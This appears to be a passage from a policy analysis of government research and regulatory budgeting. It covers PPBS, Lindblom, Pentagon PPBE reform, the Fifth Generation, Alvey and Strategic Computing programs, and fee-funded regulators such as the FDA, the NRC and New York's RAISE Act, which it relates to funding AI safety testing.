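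His claim about human capacity is too broad. An agency can compare two ways of doing one job without understanding all of public policy, as hospitals and armies regularly do. The objection is strongest when the harm is rare or new, because analysts have few past cases to count. For AI safety, nobody can yet say how many accidents another $1 million of model testing would prevent, so a table like the one for road deaths would be mostly guesses.

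### Lindblom's case for small adjustments

Before Johnson's order, Charles Lindblom, an economist and political scientist at Yale, had described a different way to choose policies in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959). He thought officials should compare a few policies that differ only slightly from the current one. They know the current policy's effects from experience, so they can predict the effects of a small change better than those of a new system. If they are wrong, they can easily reverse the change.

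People also disagree about goals. One legislator may support a testing center to protect the public and another to help American companies compete. They might never agree on which aim matters more, but they can agree to add $5 million to the center's budget. PPBS required officials to settle the objective first, so they could be held up by a disagreement that bargaining would have avoided.

Lindblom expected agencies and interest groups to watch for the effects that concerned them and to object when others ignored those effects, so no one official would need to consider everything. For example, the health department would defend ambulances if the transportation department forgot about them. A budget produced by such bargaining may reflect more facts than a plan from a small central staff.

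Lindblom's approach works badly for people who have nobody to bargain for them and, as the Israeli political scientist Yehezkel Dror objected in 1964, when current policy is a poor starting point. A $10 million program will take many years to reach $100 million through small adjustments, even if the problem needs $100 million now. A new danger may have no established agency to argue for it and no past budget to adjust. The approach is therefore better suited to correcting an AI safety program that is already a reasonable size than to deciding how large a new one should be.

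### Why agencies did not use the analysis

In *A Death in the Bureaucracy* (1973), Allen Schick, a scholar of public budgeting, argued that PPBS never became part of the routines officials used to prepare and defend a budget. The analysts who wrote the memoranda usually worked separately from the budget officers, who negotiated the actual sums in the old format and had to meet a deadline every year. Schick also blamed the rush to introduce the system in all agencies at once, with little money or leadership behind it.

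Agencies had little reason to want the analysis. An agency might lose money to another department if a study found its program ineffective, and it still had to persuade the same people in Congress if the study found the program effective. The safest course was to use the memoranda to justify what the agency already did.

Novick (1971), in *Program Analysis Revisited*, similarly wrote that managers seldom asked for analysis unless they were in a crisis. He called recruiting and training analysts the largest problem. He had promoted program budgeting at RAND for years, so he had no obvious motive to exaggerate the difficulties.

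In foreign policy, for example, the State Department tried from 1963 to record what each US agency spent in a given country and for what purpose. The Agency for International Development (AID), which ran foreign aid, had its own budget and planning methods, and had little to gain from giving another department control over them. The State Department gave up the attempt in 1967. Frederick Mosher and John Harr called it "an attempted innovation" in their account, *Programming Systems and Foreign Affairs Leadership* (1970).

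The agencies had reasons beyond self-interest to be reluctant. The U.S. Senate document questioned whether a full planning system for foreign affairs would help leaders enough to justify moving away from the "decentralized initiative" of AID, the US Information Agency and the Peace Corps. The Peace Corps, for example, might be less effective if diplomats planned its work around their own priorities. An AI testing program run from the White House could create the same problem for a laboratory whose scientists need to publish unwelcome results.

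### Committees that voted by agency

After 1965, Congress still appropriated money by agency and account, so agencies had to translate their program figures back into the old format before requesting money. Members of Congress had good reasons to keep that format, since they could compare it with earlier years and see which official to question if the money went missing.

In the road safety example, the transportation subcommittee would have to give up $50 million for barriers, which its members can show to voters. The Justice Department's subcommittee would have to find $50 million for patrols under its own ceiling. If the transportation subcommittee agreed and the other did not, the program would lose $50 million and prevent 100 fewer deaths a year. AI testing has the same difficulty today, because several subcommittees fund parts of it.

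The Pentagon has never fully solved this problem either. The Commission on PPBE Reform (2024) found that the defense budget still starts with categories such as research, procurement and operations, then divides them by service. (PPBE is the defense system's current name; the E stands for execution, or spending the money.) Officials and members of Congress mostly think about capabilities, such as air defense. To see the full cost of one, they have to collect figures from several parts of the budget.

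### Why the Pentagon kept the system

The same method lasted six years in the civilian agencies and more than sixty at the Pentagon, which helps in judging the explanations for why it ended in the civilian agencies. Defense analysts also lacked crucial knowledge, since nobody could measure how well a missile deterred a war, and Congress voted on defense money in categories that did not match the programs. Neither problem was enough to end the system at the Pentagon.

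Defense and the civilian agencies did differ in authority. McNamara ran all three services that his analysts compared, and he used the results to decide their budgets, so a general who ignored the analysis risked losing money. Outside Defense, no official below the President had that power over several departments, and a President can attend to only a few such decisions a year. Schick's explanation therefore fits the difference best, and it agrees with what Harper, Kramer and Rouse found about agency heads.

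The comparison is inconclusive. The Pentagon also had RAND's earlier research and several weapons that served the same purpose, so its options were easier to compare than schools and hospitals. A system can also survive because replacing it is too much trouble. In *On the Decline and Possible Fall of PPBS*, Harlow (1973) thought that supporters of PPBS were naive about politics and that the full system failed for the reasons early critics had predicted.

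Harlow also thought that the productive parts of PPBS did not need the rest of the system, and later experience supports him. The Pentagon had placed its analysts at the top of the organization to advise senior officials, a model that Radin describes in *The Evolution of the Policy Analysis Field*. Some civilian departments kept similar offices after 1971. The health department's office for planning and evaluation, which dates from the PPBS years, still advises the secretary. Such an office can study one decision at a time, when someone wants the answer, without having to fit every activity into a single plan.

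### What the 2024 commission found

Congress created the commission in the defense policy act for fiscal 2022. Over two years, its 14 members and their staff conducted more than 400 interviews with officials, legislators, companies and researchers. They credited the system with making leaders consider costs over several years, giving many people a say and producing budgets that officials could defend before Congress. They mainly criticized its inability to respond quickly to new threats and technology.

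Part of the delay came from the planning. The services typically developed their budgets before the Pentagon finished the guidance they were supposed to follow. Officials often wrote that guidance by consensus, so it sometimes gave no clear direction. Major disagreements then reached senior leaders late, leaving little time to analyze them.

The commission proposed a new Defense Resourcing System, in which leaders would issue shorter guidance by February of the year before the budget goes to Congress. Guidance issued in February 2027 would shape the request of February 2028, for a fiscal year that starts in October 2028. A new idea would still go unfunded for 20 months even if Congress passed the budget on time, and AI developers would release many new models in the meantime.

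The ability to move money during the year therefore matters more than a better plan. Suppose the manager of a drone program discovers a cheap new sensor in March, but the unspent money is in another budget line. The manager may transfer a small amount without asking Congress, but a transfer above a fixed threshold, called a reprogramming, needs approval. The commission wanted to raise those thresholds, which had not kept up with defense budgets, and merge some of the lines. Eventually it wanted to let the department move a small percentage of an entire appropriation, with briefings for Congress.

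This qualifies Wildavsky's defense of line items. He was thinking of broad lines for staff and supplies, which a manager can use for many purposes. Many of the Pentagon's lines are tied to a particular weapon or project, so they have the rigidity he feared from program budgeting. A line's breadth seems to matter more for flexibility than whether it names an objective or an expense.

The commission made several other proposals for the year in which the money is spent:

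- **Carrying money over.** The department could keep 5% of its operating funds for a second year. At present the money lapses, so officials rush to spend it in September, sometimes on low priorities. On a budget of $100 million, $5 million could wait for a better use. NIST's no-year money already gives its AI testers more freedom than this.
- **Paying for software.** Developing, buying and maintaining a product usually require different kinds of money. Programmers may do all three in the same week, so the commission wanted managers to be able to pay for the whole job from one kind.
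- **Starting during a stopgap.** The department could begin some new projects, and buy larger quantities for existing ones, under a continuing resolution.

These changes would weaken Congress's control over details. A legislature that has refused money for a project does not want officials to fund it anyway with money moved from elsewhere. The commission offered more frequent briefings and a shared system for budget data in return, but members of Congress would have to trust the department to use its freedom well. The department's accounts make that harder, and the Congressional Research Service's *PPBE Reform Commission Final Report Recommendations* lists faster progress toward auditable financial statements among the commission's 28 proposals.

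The Department of Defense began some of the work before the commission finished. The commission's interim report of August 2023 contained 23 recommendations, 13 of which it thought the department and Congress could carry out soon, according to the department's *DoD Implementation Plan for PPBE Interim Rpt 2023* (2024). By March 2024 the department was already implementing them, Joint Base San Antonio reported. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Robert Hale, the commission's chair and a former Pentagon comptroller, said the department could start on many of the final recommendations without Congress but that full implementation might take up to five years, which would run to March 2029.

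Congress has to agree to the changes that would loosen its own rules, and its current stopgap still bars new programs.

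## Japan's Fifth Generation project and the British and US programs it prompted

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year attempt to build computers that could draw conclusions from stored knowledge. Britain and the United States started programs in 1983, partly because they feared that Japan would overtake them. The planning budget of the 1960s had required US agencies to plan services they already ran, but these three programs required governments to plan research whose results nobody could know in advance. All three fell short of the hopes that had won them funding.

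| Program | Money | Who paid | How it could change course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation, Japan, 1982–1993 | About ¥54 billion, budgeted year by year | MITI | A new detailed plan for each stage |
| Alvey, Britain, from 1983 | £350 million, planned for five years | Two ministries, a research council and companies | Companies could refuse to pay their share |
| Strategic Computing, United States, 1983–1993 | $1.0 billion, spent | The Pentagon, through DARPA | Managers could cancel or redirect projects |

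### Hayek and Polanyi on planning

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that a central planner cannot gather the knowledge needed for good decisions, because much of it is local and short-lived. A shipping agent, for example, knows which vessels will sail half empty this week. In a market nobody has to collect such facts, because prices convey what matters. If a mine closes and tin becomes scarce, the price rises, and manufacturers use less tin without having to know about the mine.

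Basic research has no comparable prices, since an unproven idea has no buyers. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, proposed a substitute in *The Republic of Science* (1962). He compared scientists to people putting together a huge jigsaw puzzle. If each takes a few pieces home, they get nowhere. If a leader directs every move, the group works little faster than the leader could alone. They do best working in sight of one another, each looking for the next piece that somebody else's move has made possible. Scientists do this by reading one another's results, and Polanyi thought central direction would bring their cooperation to a standstill.

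He accepted that the public should pay for science but objected to officials choosing its direction. If he and Hayek were right, we would expect a planned program to miss things that people outside it know and to react slowly when others make progress.

### A ten-year plan with yearly money

MITI planned the project between 1979 and 1981 through committees whose members, about a hundred in all, held well over a hundred meetings, according to Kahaner's *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (1993), which draws on an account by the computer scientist Koichi Furukawa. The committees aimed to end the project with a prototype that had about a thousand processors, and they divided the work into three stages covering basic technologies, subsystems and the complete machine. MITI and private companies set up a new institute, ICOT, to run the project.

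The plan set goals for ten years but did not fix the budget, and MITI negotiated each year's funding with the Ministry of Finance. ICOT's own account, *R&D History of the FGCS Project*, adds that the amounts were to depend on what the researchers had achieved. The project received about ¥8 billion in its first three years, ¥22 billion in the next four and ¥21 billion from 1989 to 1991. MITI then added an eleventh year, at an estimated ¥3.6 billion, to evaluate and improve the system. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives the total as ¥54.15 billion, or $416.54 million.

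The finance ministry could have cut or ended the project in any year, much as Congress can with CAISI. Instead, the average yearly budget rose from about ¥2.7 billion in the first stage to ¥7 billion in 1989–91. The yearly budget negotiations controlled how much MITI spent but did not lead anyone to reconsider the technical approach.

### A computer built for logic

That approach was logic programming. In a logic language such as Prolog, the programmer states facts and rules and the computer works out what follows, whereas most programming languages require the programmer to list the steps the computer must take. For example, given that Ann is Ben's parent, Ben is Cara's parent, and a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can conclude that Ann is Cara's grandparent. The project measured speed in logical inferences per second, or lips, and aimed for between 100 million and 1 billion.

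The planners wanted to design the processors to run a logic language, write the operating system in that language and build the applications on top. The machines would use parallel processing, with many processors following different lines of reasoning at once.

ICOT first built a single-user workstation, then five models of a parallel inference machine. The largest had 512 processors, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum. The project passed its lower speed target of 100 million logical inferences per second. The British computer scientist David Warren wrote in his 1992 review, *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, that the best Prolog systems managed about 40,000 when MITI announced the project. The improvement was therefore at least 2,500-fold, although an inference in ICOT's later language involved slightly less work than one in Prolog.

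ICOT had to replace Prolog because the language could not express several processes running at once. Its researchers studied languages that Keith Clark and Steve Gregory, and separately Ehud Shapiro, had designed to solve this problem. Kazunori Ueda of ICOT then designed a simpler language, GHC, which became the core of the project's software. Warren's group at Bristol used ideas from GHC in its own system. This is the mutual adjustment Polanyi described, and it took place within a government plan. ICOT could change its language in response to foreign research, but it kept its commitment to logic programming and special-purpose machines.

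### Why ordinary computers caught up

A special-purpose computer has to stay faster than commercial ones for long enough to repay its cost. If it is designed to be five times as fast as a commercial computer when work begins, and commercial computers quadruple in speed every three years, its advantage disappears in about three and a half years, possibly before the designers have finished. Commercial manufacturers also spread the cost of a new chip over far more customers than a research institute has.

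Warren judged that by 1992 commercial processors equaled or beat ICOT's workstations at running logic programs. He estimated that commercial parallel computers could also come close to ICOT's large machines if someone moved ICOT's software to them. Stevens likewise wrote in *Some Thoughts on the FGCS Project* that special hardware gave these systems no performance advantage.

The planners could have allowed for the speed of ordinary computers, because chip capacity had been quadrupling about every three years. That speed was not the kind of hidden local fact that Hayek had in mind. It was harder to foresee which new chip designs would succeed, and the people who knew most about that worked for the chipmakers.

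The special hardware also kept people from using the software. ICOT gave its programs away, but outsiders could not run the large ones without buying ICOT's machines. In 1993, after the main project had ended, MITI began funding a two-year project to move the programs to standard computers.

ICOT required programmers to specify which parts of a task would run in parallel, and Warren thought this put a heavy burden on people writing complex applications. He also thought that ICOT's working language, KL1, was too close to the machine for most users and not close enough for the basic software underneath. ICOT could have chosen a better language for each purpose if it had not required one language to serve both.

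### What the defenders say

The project's defenders credit it with advancing basic research and training a generation of Japanese researchers. ICOT employed around 100 young engineers, most of them on three-year loans from companies. Warren considered these loans a handicap because ICOT could not pick most of its staff or keep them for long. But the engineers took research experience back to their employers, and Japanese computer scientists gained much closer links with colleagues abroad. Warren rated ICOT's results as equal to those of three comparable institutes in the United States and Europe.

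Treleaven (1992), in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, called the project a "major success" and thought the planning had been the most valuable part, because it brought Japan's experts together and gave industry a shared view of the future. He argued that choosing logic in 1982 had not been a mistake, because alternatives such as neural networks were still about seven years away. This supports the original choice better than the decision to keep to it, since those seven years ended around 1989, when the project's final and most expensive stage began.

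Several of these judgments come from reports for a 1992 evaluation workshop in Tokyo. Shapiro (1992), in *Report*, described speaker after speaker from the "Logic Programming Mafia" praising the project and urging two MITI officials to keep ICOT open. They had a professional interest in ICOT's survival, so their praise deserves some caution and their criticism is more persuasive. Most of them thought the software mattered more in the long run than the hardware.

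Hervé Gallaire, who had directed a European institute with similar aims, wrote in *Report on FGCS Project* that the project's scientific success was beyond dispute but that its benefits to society were well below what some people had expected. A New York Times story reprinted by San José State University was harsher, saying that the project had failed to produce technology that Japan's computer industry wanted.

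Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, replied that MITI wanted to fund basic research that would benefit the whole world and had never meant to make Japanese industry more competitive. Furukawa's account partly supports them, since it describes MITI's planners discussing a move from industrial catch-up to scientific contributions. But a project with that aim had little reason to spend so much on machines that foreign scientists did not own.

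### Alvey and the companies' half

Britain responded with the Alvey program, named after John Alvey, who chaired the committee that proposed it. The government accepted the plan in April 1983. It told Parliament that the task was "beyond the resources of any single enterprise" (Hansard, 1983), so companies, universities and other research organizations would have to work together. The program covered software engineering, advanced chips, systems that reason with expert knowledge, and ways for people to communicate with computers.

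The trade department, the defence ministry and the Science and Engineering Research Council jointly funded and managed the British programme (Hansard, 1988). The trade department required companies to pay half the cost of the research it supported, a rule that Warren still regarded as an obstacle in 1992.

Under such a rule, a company must put £1 million of its own money into a £2 million project. It will do so only if it expects to use the results, so officials learn something from its decision that they could not easily learn by asking. The public program can then draw on some of the scattered knowledge Hayek described. But companies avoid research that may take ten years to earn a return. Partly for this reason, Warren doubted that British industry would put money into continuing ICOT's work.

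The rule also reduced the influence of any one official's technical preferences, but ministers had already chosen the four fields. Keliher asked in *Policy-making in information technology* (1987) why a government that opposed "picking winners" had backed a few selected technologies, and why one that believed in competition had paid rival firms to collaborate.

Collaboration seems to have been Alvey's clearest success. In December 1988 a trade minister, Eric Forth, told Parliament that the program was bringing industry and universities together (Hansard, 1988). A minister had reason to praise the program, but its former director, Brian Oakley, agreed, though he was openly disappointed in its wider effect. In *Look Back in Alvey*, he also mentioned the pool of highly skilled technologists it had created. The commercial results were weaker. He concluded that government support for research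 is not enough to build a high-technology industry. A firm with a good prototype still needs capital, managers and customers, which a research program does not supply.

### DARPA's freedom to change its mind

The US program, Strategic Computing, was the most expensive of the three. DARPA spent $1,000,417,775.68 on it between 1983 and 1993, according to official accounts that Roland and Shiman obtained through a freedom of information request and cite in *Strategic Computing* (2002). DARPA commissioned their history but withdrew its support before they finished, so they had more access to its records than most outsiders but less than it had promised.

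Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's main computing office, pictured the program as a pyramid. Better chips and parallel computers would support advances in AI, which would lead to intelligent machines at the top. The agency's director, Robert Cooper, wanted products he could sell to Congress and the armed forces, so he added three applications with deadlines: a self-driving land vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and software to help plan naval battles.

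Japan's plan was one of several reasons the program got funding. The Reagan administration was raising defense spending, and Kahn believed the technology was ready for rapid progress. But Roland and Shiman found that Japan worried many members of Congress more than the Soviet Union did.

DARPA backed several approaches at once and divided some contracts into phases. Its computer vision program, for example, could drop a weak contractor after two years. New managers could also change priorities. Jack Schwartz, who took over the computing office in 1987, cut AI research and favored parallel computers. His successor, Barry Boehm, restored the AI funding and added small, practical applications.

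One of these, DART, helped military planners decide how to load and route ships and aircraft. It had not been part of the original plan. In 1990 the United States used it to move an army corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf. Roland and Shiman report a claim that DART's contribution to the Gulf War justified everything the program had spent on AI. The claim is hard to check, but DART was clearly useful.

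### The vehicle that DARPA canceled

The aerospace company Martin Marietta built the self-driving vehicle and was supposed to install the best vision software that university researchers produced. But the company had to give demonstrations on fixed dates, and the software was not ready, so its engineers spent much of their time finding existing techniques that would be good enough for the next demonstration.

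The demonstrations went fairly well. In November 1987, the vehicle reached 20 kilometers an hour and averaged 14, above the target of 10. It also steered around plastic trash cans at up to 8 kilometers an hour. The next day, a panel of DARPA officials and researchers visited the company. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon University praised its work but complained that the program was "too much demo-driven". DARPA dropped the deadlines and offered the vehicle to researchers for experiments. Few wanted it, and the army had no plans for robot vehicles. In April 1988, DARPA canceled the project.

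The first phase had cost over $13 million, about 1.3% of Strategic Computing's total, so the mistake was fairly cheap. The research also continued at Carnegie Mellon, which had built its own vehicle, Navlab, and kept improving it with other DARPA money. A later version drove at up to 62 miles an hour using neural networks, a method that Strategic Computing had largely dismissed.

DARPA could stop projects, but Roland and Shiman found no consistent rule for telling promising work from dead ends. They counted at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on the program. The computing office had three new permanent directors between 1985 and 1989, each with different preferences. In 1993 GAO criticized DARPA for emphasizing hardware too much when the software for parallel machines was still primitive. DARPA had favored two manufacturers, and one of them, Thinking Machines, went bankrupt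 in 1994.

DARPA never clearly told Congress that it had given up on machine intelligence. It moved the money to high-performance computing and let the old program fade. Roland and Shiman recommended that Congress require a public review after any research project of this size. Otherwise, an agency can change course without learning much from its mistakes.

### What only a plan can build

Polanyi's account works less well for things that every researcher needs but none can afford. Suppose a shared laboratory would cost $5 million and save each of 20 universities $1 million. The total benefit would be $20 million, but no university would build it alone, and each would prefer to wait for the others. Reading one another's papers would not solve this problem. Somebody has to raise the money, settle the design and decide who may use the laboratory.

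DARPA's chip-making service, MOSIS, was such a facility. It put designs from different researchers on the same silicon wafer so that they shared the manufacturing cost. This let university researchers test their own chips, as industrial researchers did. MOSIS predated Strategic Computing, which expanded it. Nobody found a way to run it as a business, and DARPA kept paying for it as a public good.

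Charles Wayne, a DARPA manager, arranged for a standard library of spoken sounds for speech recognition, and researchers tested their systems on the same samples at yearly meetings. By autumn 1989 one system could recognize a thousand words from any speaker with 94% accuracy. A laboratory working alone could have chosen samples that suited its own system. AI evaluation likewise needs tests that developers do not choose themselves.

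*Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, Bowen's review of Roland and Shiman's book, notes that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web with almost no funding while DARPA spent huge sums on AI. Critics of planning can cite this contrast, but the web ran on the internet, which grew out of a network that DARPA had planned and paid for. With both that network and MOSIS, the planners decided what facility to build and let researchers decide how to use it.

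### Where the fault lay

Central funding does not explain the failures well, because governments also paid for the successes, including GHC, DART and the speech tests. Few companies would have funded work so far from a product.

Japan's commitment to one approach did more damage because it tied the project's language, operating system, applications and hardware together, so a weakness in one affected all the others. DARPA backed several approaches, so its speech research could continue even if its vehicle project failed. Still, DARPA did not achieve machine intelligence either. Roland and Shiman concluded that planners can connect parts that exist or are within reach, as NASA did for Apollo, but cannot schedule parts that nobody has invented. No rule for changing course would have produced the missing inventions in time.

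MITI could still have saved money by testing ICOT's machines at the end of 1988, before the project's final stage. It could have run the same programs on them and on the best commercial computers, then moved the hardware money into software unless ICOT's machines were several times faster. About ¥24.6 billion, or 45% of the total, was still unspent. ICOT did make a new plan at each stage, but Warren's review suggests that the fixed milestones and promised machines left little room for such a change. In 1992 he was still asking for a comparison with the best conventional alternatives. On this evidence, Japan's main mistake was choosing a single approach, and having no rule for abandoning it made the mistake much more expensive.

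A strict test can also end good research too early. In 1982 neural networks would probably have lost a comparison with almost any established method. Stephen Squires, who managed much of DARPA's computing research, partly addressed this problem by giving small sums to many ideas and larger sums only to those that worked at a larger scale. A funder could do the same in a program such as ARIA's Safeguarded AI, which depends heavily on mathematical proof. But Squires never turned his method into rules that others could follow, and critics accused him of favoring Thinking Machines.

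## Regulators funded by fees on the industries they oversee

Yearly appropriations and multi-year settlements depend mainly on taxes, but governments can also fund regulators through fees on the companies they oversee. Two US agencies have relied on such fees for decades. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charges drug companies for reviewing their products, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) recovers most of its budget from the companies it licenses. From January 1, 2027, New York will charge large AI developers for the cost of supervising them. Fees can free a regulator from some budget disputes, but critics fear that it will be lenient with the companies that fund it.

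### What drug companies pay for

In 1991 the FDA took an average of 33 months to review a new drug. Congress responded the next year with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which let the agency charge companies fees and hire more reviewers. In return, the FDA accepted targets for how quickly it would decide on applications. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, as the trade group MichBio's *PDUFA VIII* explains.

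In fiscal 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charged a company $4.3 million to submit a drug application with clinical data, plus a yearly program fee of just over $400,000 for a drug already on the market. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, fees of all kinds supply about half of the FDA's budget. The share is higher for drug review alone, because food safety and some other work still rely mostly on appropriations.

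Congress did not want the fees to replace public money. The FDA may collect them only if its regular appropriation stays at or above the 1997 level, adjusted for inflation, and it must keep spending a minimum amount of that appropriation on drug review. If that minimum were $200 million, Congress could not cut the public share to $100 million and let fees cover the gap, because the FDA would lose the right to collect them. But the rule only sets a minimum, so the companies' share still rises whenever fees grow faster than inflation.

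The FDA still depends on the yearly budget process because Congress must approve the use of its fees in each appropriations act. During a shutdown, the agency can continue reviews with fees it has already collected, but it cannot accept new applications that require a fee.

The FDA and the industry agree on the deadlines, which are goals. The agency aims to decide on 90% of ordinary applications within ten months and 90% of priority applications within six. A company's $4.3 million fee does not guarantee approval, because the FDA can refuse the application. No law forces the FDA to meet the goals, but if it kept missing them, it would have trouble defending its fees at the next renewal.

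### The renewal due in 2027

The FDA's current authority to collect drug fees ends in September 2027, according to its *PDUFA VIII*. The agency began preparing the replacement for fiscal 2028 to 2032 with a public meeting in July 2025. Martin Makary, who led the FDA at the time, said he wanted lower fees so that small companies and academic inventors could afford to apply.

The negotiations with industry took 127 sessions, according to Orelli (2026) in *BIO 2026*. They covered more than deadlines. RAPS's *PDUFA VIII* mentions a financial reserve, fee waivers, and discounts or other incentives for companies that run early trials in the United States. That last item has little to do with the cost of reviewing a drug, which shows that officials can also use fees for industrial policy.

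The technical talks ended in May 2026, and the FDA took public comments on the proposed agreement from August 14 to October 16. It must send the final version to Congress by January 15, 2027, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*. Both sides want Congress to pass it by September 30, but BioCentury's *As PDUFA VIII talks begin, FDA wants ‘America First’ on the table* (2025) predicted that politicians would use the must-pass bill as a bargaining chip. Setting the fee for five years therefore spares the agency yearly disputes over that part of its budget for four years, but concentrates the risk in the fifth.

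### Faster reviews and the 2008 study

The FDA's average drug review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to a Wall Street Journal figure repeated in KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The fees and the deadlines were introduced together, so comparing the two years cannot separate their effects. In 2003 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and three colleagues found that the number of FDA staff mattered more to approval times than who paid for them. If so, Congress could have achieved much of the same improvement by paying for the staff with appropriations.

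Carpenter then looked at whether the deadlines had made reviews worse. According to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), he worked with the physician Jerry Avorn and a medical student, Evan James Zucker, to collect the approval times of all new molecular entities (drugs with an active ingredient the agency has not approved before) that the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004. They compared the timing of approvals before and after the 1992 law and found that, after it, decisions clustered in the last weeks before a deadline.

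They then compared the later safety records of drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with those of drugs approved at other times. The odds that a company withdrew the drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved just before a deadline. The odds of a black-box warning, the strongest the FDA requires, were 4.4 times as high. Both estimates were very uncertain because such events are rare. For withdrawals, the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.3 to 27.8.

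FDA staff objected in a letter to the same journal that the researchers had put some drugs in the wrong group. Using the agency's own records, FDA staff found no significant link. With so few withdrawals, moving a handful of drugs between groups can change the result. Carpenter stood by the finding, and in 2012 he and other colleagues again reported more safety problems among drugs approved just before deadlines. They suggested that the deadlines cut short discussion at the end of a review.

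Another possible explanation is that difficult applications take longer to review, so more of them are decided just before the deadline. Drugs approved then would be riskier whatever the FDA did. But in that case the most difficult applications should run past the deadline, and the 2008 study found fewer problems with drugs that received more time. On balance, the evidence suggests that the deadlines caused some harm, but it doesn't establish how much.

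None of this shows that the fees themselves caused harm, since a legislature could impose the same deadlines on a tax-funded regulator. The proposed agreement for 2028 to 2032 would also loosen the deadlines slightly by letting the FDA extend one at its own discretion, once per review, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). An AI testing office that promised developers an answer within 30 days would need a similar option. Without it, testers who saw a suspicious result on day 28 would have to either block the model on weak evidence or let it through.

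### How the Nuclear Regulatory Commission divides its bill

The NRC does not negotiate its total with the industry. Congress sets the agency's budget each year, and a 2019 law requires the agency to recover about 100% of it from license holders and applicants, apart from work that the law excludes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) shows how this works:

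1. **Start with the appropriation.** Congress gave the NRC $971.5 million for fiscal 2026.
2. **Subtract the excluded work.** Taxes pay for $152.6 million. After small billing adjustments, the agency must collect $818.8 million, or about 84% of its budget.
3. **Charge for specific services.** Companies pay for license reviews and inspections at $337 an hour, so a review that takes 1,000 hours costs $337,000. The agency expected to collect $188.2 million this way.
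4. **Spread the rest as annual fees.** This comes to $630.6 million, of which power reactors owe $527.6 million. The 95 reactors pay equal shares of about $5.55 million each.

Under this method, extra applications shift part of the cost from annual fees to the applicants without enlarging the budget. Annual fees rose in fiscal 2026 because the NRC expected to collect $17.2 million less in service fees, having finished one large review and found quicker ways to renew licenses.

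Dividing costs equally among reactors becomes a problem when the industry shrinks. The United States had 104 operating reactors in 2012 and 92 ten years later. If the NRC's costs for reactors had stayed the same, each remaining reactor would have owed 13% more without needing any more supervision. The NRC cut staff during those years, but many of its costs, such as the cost of writing safety rules, do not fall when a plant closes. The 2019 law required the agency to keep the annual fee per reactor, as far as practicable, at or below its 2015 level after inflation. If more plants close, the agency will have to shrink or Congress will have to pay more.

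Adding a reactor to the group that pays fees lowers each one's share. The Palisades plant in Michigan, which closed in 2022, rejoined the group for fiscal 2026. Without it, each of the other 94 reactors would have paid about $59,000 more to cover the same total.

Congress excluded some of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) work from fee recovery because it does not benefit the companies that would have to pay. For a decade from 1991, the NRC had to recover nearly its whole budget through fees, and license holders complained that they were paying for services to others. In response, Congress lowered the required share in stages from 2001, and the 2019 law replaced the percentage with a list of exclusions. In fiscal 2026, these included $14.2 million to support states that regulate radioactive material themselves, $13.7 million to cover fee exemptions for nonprofit educational institutions,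 and $14.4 million for general homeland security.

Other exclusions promote the industry. Since October 2025, companies that want to build advanced reactors have paid less than half the normal hourly rate for certain reviews. The reduced rate started at $148 an hour, and the fiscal 2026 rule raised it to $154. Taxpayers cover $19.4 million of overhead that these companies would otherwise help pay.

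The fees gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) little independence from the President. Although its budget grew by $27.4 million, the NRC expected to have about 121 fewer full-time staff for its core work than in fiscal 2025, a loss of 7%, mainly because people accepted the administration's offers to resign. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to set fixed deadlines for its decisions and to cap its review fees so that it would meet those deadlines. The caps took effect in August 2026, and the deadlines will follow in a separate rule. Once a review reaches its cap, the applicant pays nothing for additional hours, so the agency has a financial reason to finish.

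### New York's charge on AI developers

New York has the clearest example of a fee on frontier developers. Its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and amended in March 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Only "large frontier developers" pay the fee, and the act defines them as developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

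The money pays for the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which already charges banks and insurers for supervising them. Developers will send DIGIT reports of serious incidents, usually within 72 hours, and summaries of their own risk assessments. DIGIT hired its first full-time employee in September 2026, according to the radio station WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. By late November the state had opened a registration portal and was telling developers to register by January 1, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

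Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the department charges the developers "in pro rata shares" for all direct and indirect costs of administering the act. The fee clause does not specify whether the shares depend on revenue, the number of models or something else, so the department will have to choose a measure.

A developer that does not pay on time can face a penalty equal to the amount it owes. One that fails to register can be fined $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, a small sum for a company with $500 million in revenue. The act also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless they register and pay their share, which is a stronger deterrent. A state spokesperson declined to explain how officials would enforce registration, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

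New York's industry assessment gives its oversight office a recurring source of income, but the state has not created one for evaluation. Much of the state's model testing will take place at a separate center at Binghamton University, which started with $55 million in donations and capital.

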